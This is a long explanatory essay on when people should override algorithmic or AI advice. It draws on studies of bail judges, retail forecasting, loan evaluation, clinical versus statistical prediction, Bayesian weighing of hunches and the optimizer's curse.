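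For this comparison, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Among the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, for example, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate in this group, drew a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 13.8% if judges had released the whole group. They repeated the procedure for other score cutoffs.

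Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all badly.

The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, these judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The differences were more than luck, because judges who did badly in the earlier half of their cases tended to do badly in the later half too.

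The judges may have had goals that the researchers didn't measure. For example, a judge might accept more missed court dates in order to prevent more violent crimes. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They were also similar within groups of defendants of the same race, age or education. These checks make it less likely that other goals explain most of the gap.

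### What does "no better than random" mean?

Angelova and colleagues also report that nearly 70% of the judges made override decisions that were no better than random. Two definitions of the random benchmark are possible here, and they give different results.

In a hypothetical example, a judge must release 80 of 100 defendants. An algorithm recommends releasing 80 low-risk defendants, 10% of whom would commit misconduct, and detaining 20 high-risk defendants, 40% of whom would commit misconduct if released. If the judge follows the algorithm, she can expect 8 cases of misconduct.

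Suppose she swaps ten defendants from each group, chosen at random. She then releases 70 low-risk defendants, who account for 7 expected cases, and 10 high-risk defendants, who account for 4, for a total of 11. If she ignores the algorithm and releases 80 of the 100 defendants at random, she can expect 12.8 cases.

| How the judge chooses 80 defendants to release | Expected cases of misconduct | Share of those released |
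|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm | 8 | 10% |
| Follows the algorithm, then makes ten random swaps | 11 | 13.75% |
| Draws names from a hat | 12.8 | 16% |

Random overrides, as defined in the second row, are the right baseline for testing whether a judge's choice of overrides contains useful information. A judge who made 10 swaps and ended up with 9 cases of misconduct would have chosen them better than chance, but still done worse than if she had followed every recommendation.

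Angelova and colleagues used the benchmark in the third row. They estimated what would happen if a judge released the same share of all defendants at random, without looking at the algorithm's advice. This benchmark is easier to beat than random overrides, which keep most of the algorithm's information, so a judge who can't beat it has chosen her overrides worse than chance would have. Every judge who does worse than random overrides also does worse than the algorithm, so the share of judges who do worse than random overrides should be between 69% and 90%.

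The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost 100%. The 90% estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been lower, at 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to nearly 15 cases for every 100 people arrested, because detention did prevent some. But the judges chose whom to detain so poorly that they prevented less misconduct than they would have by detaining the same number of people at random.

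### What did the better judges do differently?

A judge can do worse than chance if she consistently responds to the wrong facts. To find out which facts mattered, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. The rest included some judges who were probably about as good as the algorithm or slightly worse, so the comparison may understate how unusual the best judges were.

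The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. Years of experience made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. The only background that did was police work, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

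The better and worse judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm did have. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered helped them. The worse judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by consistently weighing the algorithm's facts as they usually did and ignoring everything else.

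Some of the unhelpful information was in the report that every judge received. The worse judges were more likely to detain defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release defendants with an aggravating factor on file, such as a perceived threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

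The worse judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. The better judges hardly changed. The extra caution didn't noticeably reduce misconduct among the people the worse judges released, and it soon wore off.

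In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to race. They were also more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the worse judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage may come from helping defendants behave well rather than from predicting who would.

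When the researchers replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model trained on the same facts, misconduct fell by another 0.4 percentage points on average, and the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Angelova and colleagues have since published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reporting the same 90–10 split among judges.

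### Changing the order or changing the forecast

Two field experiments with car-parts retailers had opposite results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Merchants in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) could instead change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the system alone.

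One explanation is that people know useful things about demand but are bad at working out how to act on them. The stock manager may be right that roadworks will halve her sales, but still cut her order too far because she forgets how little a few leftover units cost her. If she changes the forecast instead, the software can work out the order using her knowledge and the right costs. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) drew a similar lesson from the first experiment, suggesting that buyers choose which products to stock and leave the algorithm to distribute them among the stores.

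The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* describes eight laboratory experiments by Flicker (2025) that further support this explanation. Flicker's method takes managers' forecasts, corrects them for the managers' usual biases, and calculates orders from the results. It did better than the managers' own orders and better than an algorithm working without them. The two retail experiments can't establish the explanation alone, because they differed in more than where the merchants intervened.

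In both experiments, products whose sales were still growing benefited most from overrides. In the first, overrides raised profits for these products and lowered them for mature and declining ones. A new product has little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, so a merchant who has talked to suppliers and mechanics may well know more.

In the second experiment, the 20% of products with the highest total margins accounted for 97% of the improvement, according to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants' changes made little difference for most other products and reduced profits for some low-margin ones. Merchants changed about 80% of the forecasts for established products, whether or not much money was at stake.

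The appendix also derives a condition for when an adjustment makes a forecast less noisy. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the change that a person makes, so that the error after the change is ε + η. Its variance is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But their adjustments also add variance of their own, so people with real private information can still make forecasts worse. Forecasts improve only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η).

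Suppose the software is equally likely to overestimate demand by 40 units or underestimate it by 40, and the manager always moves its forecast by 20. If she moves it the right way, the error falls to 20, and if she moves it the wrong way, the error rises to 60. Without her changes, the average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, is 1,600. If she is right half the time, it rises to (400 + 3,600) / 2 = 2,000. She has to be right at least 62.5% of the time to keep it from rising.

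The merchants passed this test. Their changes had a variance of 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181, and it was −2,065. They seem to have known which particular forecasts were wrong, rather than just correcting for forecasts that were always too high, because they hardly changed the average forecast.

Human overrides don't always improve decisions. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information their algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Their downward changes usually improved the forecasts, especially when large. If an algorithm tends to guess too high, a person can improve its forecasts by lowering them without knowing anything about the product, but a simple statistical correction could do the same.

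### Knowing when to disagree

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell which overrides help. They ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone.

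In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually right. Decisions improved because evaluators corrected its mistakes in a small number of cases. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often.

The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons listed for it. It might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a long record of repayment as the main factors. An evaluator can notice that conflict without any private information. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate, but not much more frequent. They approved more of the applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly rejected, without a significant increase in bad loans.

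People are often not this selective. In experiments on predicting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to give an algorithm's advice the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm didn't use. A stock manager who always moves a third of the way towards the software's forecast would give it too much weight in the week of the roadworks, and probably too little in an ordinary week. Telling people which facts the algorithm had used helped, because they could see whether their own information was new.

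### Taking discretion away

Removing human judgment is another way to measure its value. In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a large backlog of cases against companies. Managers normally chose which legal analyst would handle each case. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested what happened when an algorithm assigned the cases instead.

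The algorithm first produced a list of cases for each analyst. It was designed to maximize the number of cases completed while keeping workloads even. The agency gave these lists to a randomly chosen group, which ended up with 56 analysts and 833 cases. For the other 39 analysts, the agency erased the lists and asked managers to distribute the 572 cases as they saw fit.

By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences among cases and analysts, the researchers estimated that automation lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points. They found no difference in fines or in how often companies appealed.

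The managers seem to have done better because they knew their staff. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm spread those cases almost evenly. Most of the loss from automation was in complex cases. The agency could have recorded analysts' experience and added it to the algorithm, but managers also knew things that were harder to record, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure.

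The evidence is only suggestive. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the algorithm had no effect. Managers also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, which may have helped them make better assignments. The experiment didn't test overrides, because the managers never saw the algorithm's lists for their own analysts. If they had edited those lists, the results might have been better than with either method alone, or their changes might have been as poor as the bail judges'.

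### Evidence from many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence. It covers 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

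The result also depended on who was more accurate alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate, but adding a person to a more accurate AI tended to make its decisions worse. The veto calculation predicts a similar pattern, since a person who is wrong more often than the algorithm will usually block more good proposals than bad ones.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. People may now be less likely to improve on an AI system's decisions, because the system makes fewer mistakes for them to catch. But current systems can also discuss a case with people, which might help them notice the mistakes that remain. The averages from these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

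In *Man and Machine*, a more recent review covering the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk-assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They point out that a tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because judges may ignore it. They found high rates of overriding but limited evidence on when it helps. Trials that randomise which judges see the advice can measure its effect more directly.

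Their review also shows why there is still room for human judgment. One measure of a risk tool is how often it gives a higher score to a defendant who would commit misconduct than to one who wouldn't. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time. In a systematic review of six pretrial tools, the tools were right 64% to 73% of the time. An algorithm can therefore be better than most judges and still make many mistakes that a well-informed person could correct.

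### When the final say has other benefits

Overrides can be useful even if they don't make the advice more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a study in which customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI system alone or from an AI system and a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement made the advice no worse, and customers were more willing to follow it, especially when it involved riskier investments. They trusted the advice more, although they didn't seem to think the banker had improved it.

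Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-advisor, an automated service that recommends changes to people's investments. They compared the returns of investors who could accept or ignore each recommendation with what those investors would have earned if the service had made every change automatically. The investors earned only slightly less with the power to refuse, so leaving people in control could be worthwhile if it made them even slightly more willing to use such a service.

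### Legal duties to allow overrides

Some laws require that people be able to override computed advice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and to stay aware of the danger of automation bias.

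The Act originally set this duty to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued against relying on such policies because he concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. Worse, he thought, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and lets them blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. He proposed that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any planned human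 oversight works.

The bail study supports much of this. Judges in that city were completely free to override the computed advice, and most of them made decisions worse by doing so. A rule that guarantees people the power to override doesn't ensure that they use it well.

The best argument for allowing overrides is that they mainly protect against rare disasters, which an average error rate can easily hide. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 proposals, of which 9,900 would each gain $10 and 100 would each lose $500. Accepting them all earns $49,000. A supervisor who wrongly blocks 5% of the good proposals but catches 80% of the bad ones makes 575 overrides, and 495 of them, or 86%, are mistakes. Yet the total rises to $84,050, because blocking a bad proposal saves fifty times as much as blocking a good one loses.

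This supervisor is wrong about five times as often as the algorithm, so the earlier rule that a veto helps only if the person makes fewer mistakes doesn't hold when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included a version of this idea in their model, in which the human is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake.

But the reply works only if people catch the disasters, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will. The bail study also gives the reply little support, because the judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers gave serious crimes more weight. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right even for someone who wants to keep the power to override. An agency could test its supervisors by inserting a few serious errors among the algorithm's recommendations and counting how many they catch.

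Lenders could do something similar with their existing records. Lu recommends they set rules for when staff may override a recommendation, and regularly check how overrides affect wrongful rejections and bad loans. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, so the judges can learn which private information is worth using. They also conclude that no single policy will suit all judges, because a rule that stops most judges from doing harm would also stop the best ones from improving on the algorithm.

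## When should intuition outweigh a calculation?

Anyone who can override computed advice needs a way to tell when to trust their own judgment instead. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl contrasted two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts in the same way every time. Either method can use any kind of fact. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, and a doctor can interpret a test score intuitively.

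Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared statistical prediction with expert judgment. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Meehl had originally concluded that the experts did better in one study, but its statistics turned out to be faulty.

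In a 1943 study, college counsellors and a simple equation each predicted the grades of first-year students. The equation used only an aptitude test and the student's high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

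*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly better in 8. "Clearly better" meant a gap roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference.

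Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published research in 1970 in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no extra information, but they always gave the same answer for the same case.

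These studies mostly compared experts working alone with formulas working alone. An expert who has seen the formula's answer has an easier job, because she only has to recognise when it is wrong.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which anyone should abandon a formula. Suppose a formula based on age, profession and temperament gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the data had one. The doctor should ignore the 90% and predict that the professor will stay at home.

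The doctor doesn't need any special feeling for professors to do this. She has one fact that the formula lacks, and its effect is obvious. The roadworks outside the stock manager's shop are a similar fact, but their effect on sales is harder to judge than a broken leg's effect on a trip to the cinema.

Some clinicians have drawn a much broader conclusion, that statistics about groups are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer with a story about a prisoner who has to play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. He will take the revolver with one bullet, even though he is a unique individual and will only play once.

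They acknowledge a real difficulty: a person belongs to many groups with different statistics. The professor belongs to the group "professors of his age and temperament", but also to "people who broke a leg today". The broken leg is a reason to use the statistics for the second group, where hardly anyone goes out, rather than to give up statistics.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* gives one reason these mistakes are hard to avoid. If an algorithm is right 75% of the time and a person 65%, the person will sometimes be right when the algorithm is wrong. But she can rarely tell which cases those are, and if there were a reliable way to tell,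 someone could build it into the algorithm.

### Weighing a hunch against a machine

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how strong a hunch has to be to outweigh a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is.

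Suppose that yes and no are equally likely at the outset. A machine that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, predicts yes. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4 in favour of yes. A person whose hunches are right 65% of the time has a hunch that the answer is no, with a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.857, in favour of no. If the two make their errors independently, the odds are

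4 / 1.857 ≈ 2.15 to 1 in favour of yes

which is a probability of about 68%. The hunch has lowered the probability from 80%, but yes is still the better answer. For no to become more likely, the person's evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 4.

| Accuracy of the person's "no" | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.86 | 68% |
| 75% | 3 | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% |
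| 95% | 19 | 17% |

A broken leg easily passes this test. The formula's 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go to the cinema. If a fresh fracture is, say, 200 times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among those who stay at home, the odds fall to 9 to 200, and the probability to about 4%.

A weak hunch can still change a decision when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an operation is worth its risks only if the patient has at least a 75% chance of having the disease. The machine's estimate of 80% is high enough to operate, but the combined estimate of 68% is not. The surgeon would be right to wait, even though the patient probably has the disease. She can use both opinions to estimate the probability, although she has to make a single decision. This answers Grove and Meehl's objection that the two methods can't be used together because a dental school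 can't both admit and reject the same applicant.

The more accurate a machine is compared with a person, the stronger the person's evidence must be to justify overriding it. Suppose an AI system and a physician diagnose the same simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI is right 80% of the time on both very hard and more typical cases, while the physician is right 40% of the time on the very hard cases and 50% on the more typical ones.

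If the AI's and the physician's errors are independent, the AI alone will be right in 48% of the hard cases (0.8 × 0.6) and the physician alone in 8% (0.4 × 0.2). When only one of them is right, it will be the AI six times as often as the physician in hard cases and four times as often in typical ones. These ratios will be higher if the same cases tend to be difficult for both. A physician who disagrees with such a system needs more than a general impression that it is wrong. But a physician may have more private information in a real clinic than in a simulation, such as a patient's limp or his frightened look when a relative answers for him.

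### When does experience make intuition trustworthy?

People rarely know how often their hunches are right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust a professional's intuition without that information. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition he admired, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about a lot but mostly agreed.

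Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in her memory, and the memory supplies an answer. For that answer to be reliable, the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

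Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests confirmed it, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a formula built from the published signs would have missed them. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Once the researchers had written the cues down, they could teach them to new nurses, and could presumably have added them to a formula too.

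Choosing individual shares fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was too cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Traders therefore have no reliable cues to learn from that information, even with years of experience.

People can learn the wrong lesson even in a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to spot which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

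In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly. Bail judges get one-sided feedback because they never learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released. Even so, about one in ten of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm, so some individuals may be skilled even when conditions for learning are poor.

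An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition should outweigh a calculation. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the evidence seems, and weak evidence can seem very consistent when it repeats the same information. People who are skilled at one task also become confident in related tasks where they have no skill. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

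The stock manager probably has good intuition about how much milk will sell on an ordinary Tuesday. She has ordered milk hundreds of times and learned within days whether she had ordered too much, although when it sold out she couldn't tell how much more she could have sold. She has no comparable practice at predicting demand for a new kind of product, though her years in the shop may make her feel that she does.

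Kahneman and Klein concluded that algorithms clearly outperform people in two opposite conditions. When cues are weak, algorithms are better at detecting them and use them consistently. When the environment is almost perfectly predictable, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Skilled intuition has the best chance between these extremes, where the cues are good but someone has to notice them.

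### Simple rules for an uncertain world

An algorithm also needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon change. Much of the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work concerns situations that lack these. He calls this uncertainty, which covers ambiguity and cases where some possible outcomes are unknown. He argues that under uncertainty, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than a complex method that tries to use it all.

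One of his favourite examples is dividing money equally among all available investments. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of data. None of the 14 was consistently better. They have to estimate how each investment will perform and how its returns will move with the others, and errors in those estimates lead to bad portfolios. The researchers calculated that with 25 investments, the standard optimising method would need about 250 years of data to beat an equal split.

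The equal split makes a systematic error by treating all investments alike, but a few strange years in the data can't throw it off. A complex method makes less of that error but is more easily misled by unusual data. Which problem matters more depends on how much data there is and whether the future will resemble it. Grove and Meehl describe a similar tradeoff in clinical prediction, where formulas with carefully fitted weights did best overall. But when the ideal weights differ a lot between two groups of patients, a formula that weights every factor equally will usually work better than one fitted to the wrong group.

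This argument favors simple calculations over complicated ones and supports intuition only indirectly, since splitting money equally is still a formula. Gigerenzer also claims, in *Gut Feelings* (2007), that many intuitions are simple rules that people apply without being aware of them. Where that is true, a hunch can have the same advantage as the equal split, but, as is common in human judgment, a person may apply the rule differently from one day to the next.

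In new situations, people also have to watch for failures that nobody planned for. Behavioral Scientist describes how the first American astronauts, who were test pilots, demanded manual controls for a largely automatic spacecraft. Some of their early interventions were dangerous. Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems running together for ten minutes and ran out of fuel during re-entry. But when the automatic system on John Glenn's flight started wasting fuel, he switched it off until re-entry, then turned it back on and corrected its small remaining error by hand.

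Glenn could see that the automatic system was malfunctioning, so he didn't need to be better than it at steering to justify overriding it. This is a broken-leg case in which the fault is in the machine itself. Most of the studies in which formulas beat experts involve routine decisions in stable conditions, so they provide little evidence about a case like his.

### Giving every hunch the same weight

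In the previous examples, a person's evidence was sometimes worth almost nothing and sometimes decisive, so giving it a constant weight leads to errors. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong observed this constant weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, where participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. The constant weighting raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

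Suppose the stock manager always averages the software's forecast and her own. In an ordinary week the software forecasts 400 units, she guesses 340, and customers want 400. Her compromise of 370 is 30 too low. In the week of the roadworks the software still forecasts 400, she guesses 220, and customers want 200. Her compromise of 310 is 110 too high. She would have done much better by using the software's forecast in the first week and her own in the second.

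Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined them. Another intervention reduced errors by 34%. It steered people towards using their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast, rather than averaging that forecast with a complete one of their own. The manager would start from 400, estimate how much the roadworks alone will affect sales, and perhaps halve the forecast. She would leave out her general feeling about how much the shop sells, which the software can probably estimate better than she can.

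### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation that gave 68% assumed that the machine and the person make independent errors. Often they don't, because both have looked at some of the same facts. If their errors were independent and the person's hunch agreed with the machine's yes, the odds of yes would be 4 × 1.857, or about 7.4 to 1, and the probability 88%. But if the hunch comes entirely from facts that the machine has already used properly, the probability should stay at 80%, whether the hunch points to yes or no.

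The stock manager makes this mistake, counting the roadworks twice, if the software has already cut its forecast from 800 to 400 because of them and she then halves the order again.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, a person and an AI each hold a number of equally informative clues about a yes-or-no question, and some of the clues are the same. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If she treats them all as new and gives them full weight, the AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone whenever λ is above one half and

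AI's clues < (2λ − 1) × person's clues

Suppose she has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which she already knew. Then λ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6 × 10 = 6 clues. The AI has only five, so its help makes her less accurate. If she would be right 76.0% of the time alone, she will be right 75.8% of the time with the AI. If she used only the one new clue, her accuracy would be 77.1%.

In this model, double-counting an AI's evidence at full weight leaves a person less than 1.5 percentage points worse off than if they worked alone, even in the worst case. Double-counting is therefore unlikely to explain large losses by itself.

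Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out that people ignored overlap completely, but couldn't show how well people allowed for it. There was little overlap to ignore, about 0.2 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

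People's larger mistake was to give the AI only about a quarter of the weight it should have had under Bayes' rule. When they disagreed with the stronger model, GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. This rule would have followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. Accepting all of GPT-4o's answers would have raised it to 88.4%.

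With the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than people. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read the AI's reasoning, which the rule couldn't use. The loan evaluators who noticed when a recommendation conflicted with the reasons given for it had the same advantage. Finding a flaw in an argument is a better reason to override it than feeling sure of one's first answer. Both models are much weaker than current ones, whose flaws may be harder to find.

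Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and failed to allow for the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Unless someone could correct these mistakes, the best arrangement was to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

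Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a study of fact-checking. People underused the AI mainly because they overrated their own judgment, and less because they doubted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and to give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added very little.

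### How a correct calculation can mislead

Sometimes the option that a careful calculation ranks highest feels too good to be true. That feeling can be right even if every estimate in the calculation is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose the stock manager's software estimates the profit from three new products, each of which would really earn $10,000. Its estimates are unbiased but typically miss by about $2,000 (their standard deviation). She picks the product with the highest estimate, which the software has probably overestimated. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the three estimates is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, or $1,700. With ten equally profitable products, the average overestimate would be about 1.54 standard deviations,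 or $3,100.

Her choice is no worse than any other in this example, but she will be disappointed. If she picked a product at random, its estimate would be right on average. But if the products really differed, she would lose the benefit of choosing the one that looked best.

The Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards what is normal for options of that kind:

corrected estimate = typical value + *k* × (estimate − typical value)

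Here *k* is the variance of the options' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's errors. This is the same precision formula as for taking advice, except that past experience of similar options replaces the first guess. If the probabilities behind the correction are right, the corrected estimate for the winning option is no longer too high on average.

Suppose that new products typically earn $10,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000. An estimate of $14,000 whose error also has a standard deviation of $2,000 has a *k* of one half, so the corrected figure is $12,000. A rougher estimate of $20,000, with an error of $6,000, has a *k* of 4/(4 + 36), or 0.1, so it falls to $11,000. The product with the lower original estimate is now the better choice. When the estimates are equally reliable and the products are of the same kind, the correction lowers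 the winner's figure but doesn't change the ranking.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to donations in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). A rough calculation can make a speculative charity look hundreds of times better than one with a solid record. Karnofsky argued that such a calculation should change donors' minds only a little, and that donors who give to whichever charity has the highest number ignore this. In his view, an intuition that a figure is implausible often reflects knowledge about how the world works that a formal estimate leaves out.

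The correction can be so large that, past a certain point, a higher estimate is a reason to expect less. Suppose that charities' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that each estimate's standard error is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 then falls to 0.5, but an estimate of 10 falls to about 0.1.

This result depends on assuming a bell curve, in which extreme values hardly ever occur. If a few charities really do hundreds of times as much good as a typical one, a donor who assumes a bell curve will dismiss them almost regardless of the evidence. Under a distribution that allows for such outliers, the donor would discount a high estimate less. Karnofsky's argument shows that donors should adjust rough estimates, but the size of the adjustment depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

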